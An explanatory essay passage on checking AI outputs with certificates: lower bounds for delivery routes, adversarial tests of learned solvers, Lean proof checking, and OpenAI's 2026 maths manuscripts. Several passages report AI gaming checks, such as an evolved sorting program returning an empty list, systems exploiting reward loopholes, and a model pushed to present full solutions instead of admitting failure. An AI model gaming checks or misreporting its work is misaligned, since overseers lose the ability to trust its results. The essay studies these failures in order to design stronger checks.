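With a reliable check, a bad guess wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer, as in Kharma and Schintke's Go solver. If the guesses are bad enough, the system returns no answer, which is usually much safer than presenting a wrong one as correct.

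A certificate for one claim may be useless for a closely related one. A delivery route of 1,050 km certifies that a route of that length exists, since anyone can add up the distances, but it does not show that no 900 km route exists.

### A lower limit on every route

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits each city once and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are 19 × 18 × … × 3 different tours, or about 6 × 10^16, so comparing them all is impractical. The courier company needs a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than.

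One way to get a lower bound is to draw a circle around each city so that no two circles overlap. Every tour has to enter and leave each circle, covering at least the radius each time, so no tour can be shorter than twice the sum of the radii. If the radii add up to 500 km, every tour is at least 1,000 km long. To check this certificate, a computer only has to confirm that no two cities are closer together than the sum of their radii.

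Now suppose a program proposes a tour of 1,050 km. The shortest tour is at least 1,000 km long, so the optimality gap is at most

(1,050 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 5%

whatever produced the tour. The real gap may be smaller. If the shortest tour is actually 1,030 km long, the proposed one is only 1.9% longer, and the rest of the 5% comes from a weak bound.

Circles alone give a weak bound when cities form clusters. For two groups of three cities, with 10 km between neighbours in a group and 100 km between the groups, circles with a radius of 5 km give a bound of only 60 km. But a ring 90 km wide fits around one of the groups, and every tour must cross it twice, which adds 180 km and raises the bound to 240 km. A tour with two links of 100 km and four of 10 km is exactly that long, so no tour is shorter.

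Software finds good bounds by solving a relaxed version of the problem, which is easier because it drops the rule that a tour must use a link between two cities fully or not at all. The relaxed version can use a fraction of a link, such as half. The fractions at each city must add up to 2, and for any group that leaves out at least one city, the fractions on the links leaving the group must add up to at least 2. Every real tour obeys these rules, so the shortest relaxed solution cannot be longer than the shortest tour. When no detour is shorter than the direct link, the length of this solution equals the best bound that circles and rings can give. On maps of randomly placed cities, it is usually within about 1% of the length of the shortest tour.

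Exact solvers combine such bounds with a systematic search. One of them, Concorde, found a tour through 85,900 points from a chip design problem and proved it was the shortest. Learned solvers are therefore little needed for plain maps of moderate size, but researchers hope they will be faster, or will adapt more easily to problems with delivery times and vehicle capacities.

### How good learned routes are

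In *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) trained a network to build a tour one city at a time, rewarding it more for shorter tours. They tested it on random maps of the size it had trained on. When the network always chose the most probable next city, its tours were on average 1.8% longer than the shortest possible tour for 50 cities and 4.5% longer for 100. Sampling 1,280 tours for each map and keeping the shortest reduced these gaps to 0.5% and 2.3%.

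Choosing the best of many candidates was risky in translation because the software ranked them by a learned estimate of quality and tended to pick outputs that the estimate rated too highly. Delivery routes can be ranked by their length, which is what the company wants to minimise, so more candidates can only help.

In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), Joshi, Cappart and colleagues report that learned solvers came close to conventional ones at the small sizes used in training but could not generalize to maps of practical size. Larger maps are a distribution shift. If ten times as many cities lie in the same square, neighbouring cities are about three times closer together, so the network has to compare distances that rarely mattered in training. It also has to make ten times as many choices in a row.

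Recent work reports smaller losses. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) describes three models, each trained on maps of one size (100, 500 or 1,000 cities) and tested on all three. The models trained on small maps did only modestly worse on larger ones, and those trained on large maps did almost as well on 100 cities. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the sizes differ by a factor of ten at most. The method also combines a network with a step that solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which links can be fractional. Solving the relaxed problem and converting its solution into tours take most of the computing time. Size remains an active research problem, as the titles of *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026) and *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer* (2026) suggest. The second paper is about learned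 local search, which improves an existing tour rather than building one from scratch.

A map of the usual size can also defeat a learned solver. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, added cities to maps in such a way that they knew the new shortest tour without having to solve the problem again. Inserting a city Z between two cities A and B lengthens a tour by

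d(A, Z) + d(Z, B) − d(A, B)

where d is the distance. Suppose the shortest tour of the old map is 1,000 km long and passes directly from P to Q. Inserting Z there costs 6 km, and between any other two cities it would cost at least 8 km. Removing Z from any tour of the new map leaves a tour of the old one, which is at least 1,000 km long. Every new tour is therefore at least 1,006 km long, and inserting Z between P and Q achieves this.

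Such a change should barely affect a solver that has learned the problem well, but Geisler and colleagues found that the solvers they tested performed badly after small changes. Their software searched for harmful changes, as did the program that beat KataGo, so the result does not measure how often an ordinary map would cause the same failures.

The courier company can protect itself without knowing which maps are harmful. It can compute a lower bound for every day's route, and if the gap is 3% on most days but 20% today, it can give today's map to a conventional solver. A weak bound will sometimes cause a false alarm, but a bad route always has a large gap. Delivery times, vehicle capacities and one-way streets each require changes to the relaxed problem and can make the bounds much weaker. The bounds also apply only to the distances in the company's data, so if the data include a bridge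 that closed last week, the proven 5% is not guaranteed on the real roads.

### What Lean checks

Someone also has to check a mathematical proof, and at research level this can take experts months. When OpenAI's model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, the company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

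Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from theorems already proved. Polu, Han and Sutskever, who built an early learned prover for Lean, compare the proofs such a system accepts to assembly code, which is hard for people to write. People and AI models instead write tactics, higher-level commands that search for the low-level steps. A faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks the steps it produces.

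Lean also lets users leave gaps in proofs. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and users can add axioms that assume anything, including the theorem itself. A reader should therefore check the axioms a proof uses, which Lean lists with a single command.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), learns by generating proofs that Lean checks. It resembles the self-taught game programs, with tactics as moves and unfinished proofs as positions. Self-play can label a lost position as won, as it did in Connect Four, but a proof that passes Lean's kernel does prove the formal statement.

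AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems that another model had translated from ordinary language. Many translations were imperfect, but this did little harm because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem is still useful for training.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth. The programs produced no proof for the other two. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some proofs took days of computing, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

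A year later, an OpenAI model scored 35 points on the 2025 problems by writing proofs in ordinary language, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The proofs needed no translation into Lean, but three former medallists had to grade them, which is feasible for six problems but not for hundreds.

### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by one of its models, each with a Lean proof, in the 249-page *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A machine can re-check each proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes, so a reader who trusts Lean only has to check the formal statements rather than the proofs.

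The release of 6 October 2026 was far larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

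A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong plus or minus sign in one of them invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

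Reports differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The Infobae article also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

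Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only the errors found almost immediately. There is reason to expect more, because OpenAI instructed the model to present a full solution even if a problem was open, which gave it little encouragement to admit failure. Suppose it failed on 3,600 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each. A reviewer who catches 95% of wrong proofs would let 180 through, almost half as many as the 400 correct ones. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's actual selection may have been much stricter.) Lean would reject practically all 3,600, however plausible they looked.

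Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs before the others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have been sensible, although a Lean proof does not show that a result is new or interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

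### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if someone forgets to require that a, b and c be positive, a program can refute the formal statement in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. This refutation is correct, but it doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem.

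A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. Any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true, because there is no such number. Contradictory conditions can be much harder to spot when they are spread over several pages of definitions. Some of Lean's conventions also differ from those of ordinary mathematics, such as defining 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

In one project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, AI agents contribute proofs and Lean's kernel checks every one. According to the project's description, even an adversarial agent "cannot poison the library". The kernel does reject false proofs, but an agent could still add a true theorem with a misleading name or definition.

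Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model's Lean code used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof therefore shows that the theorem is true but does not confirm the written argument.

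The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026, the company announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. A second model translated the proof into Lean. One step of the written proof limits how much a function can vary, given limits on another function and its derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on). To control m derivatives of the first function, the written version needs limits on m + 4 derivatives of the second. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. The two versions also sum different infinite series in their proofs. Another estimate differs in both its content and its proof.

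Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the prize question is answered, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof still have to check it by hand.

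That conclusion holds only if the formal theorem matches the prize problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that by 20 September, nobody outside the company seemed to have announced that they had checked this. Checking the match is a smaller task than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and fluid equations.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully. They show that the general problem is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in all cases. A group of experts can still agree on what a particular statement means, and it helps if they do so before anyone tries to prove it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind started an open collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, as Boris's *Formalization of Erdős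 problems* recounts, and anyone can inspect those statements and report mistakes.

### How a search finds the gaps in a checker

A gap in a checker matters more when a program searches for answers that pass. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a million, someone who submits a single answer will almost certainly not run into the gap, but a search that tries ten million bad answers will find about ten that pass. If the search keeps whichever answer scores best, it may return one of them.

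*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an evolutionary program meant to repair a faulty sorting program. It made random changes and kept the versions that did best on tests of whether the output numbers were in order. One version always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

The tests checked that the output was in order, but not that it contained exactly the same numbers as the input. A check of both conditions is complete, and a search can get around it only through a bug in the checking program. But people tend to notice a missing condition only after a search has exploited it, because no human programmer would think of submitting an empty list.

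In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of them by exploiting loopholes in a reward or getting around limits that developers thought were firm. They argue that modern language models can make this problem worse. The same search ability also produces real discoveries, so strengthening the checker is usually better than weakening the search.

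Rounding is a common source of error when checking numerical answers. If a route checker rounds every distance down to whole kilometres, a hop of 0.9 km counts as zero, and an optimiser will favour routes with many short hops. The final check should use exact arithmetic, or at least round in the direction that makes the answer look worse. For Lean proofs, a second kernel written by other programmers can repeat the check, so that a bug in just one kernel doesn't let a false proof through.

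### Which tasks allow an exact check

An exact check requires a condition that a computer can test and that captures what the user wants. Factoring, sorting, scheduling and formal proof often have such a condition. The check may still cover only part of the claim. For example, a computer can immediately confirm that a Go move is legal, but nobody knows of a short proof that a computer could check to confirm that the move is the best one on a full-size board.

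Medicine and language mostly lack such a condition. No formula defines a tumour by the pixels of a mammogram, or a faithful translation by its words. Software can still check some necessary conditions exactly, for example that a prescribed dose is below a set maximum, or that every number in a discharge letter appears in its translation. The German sentence that tells a patient to stop taking her tablets would pass both checks.
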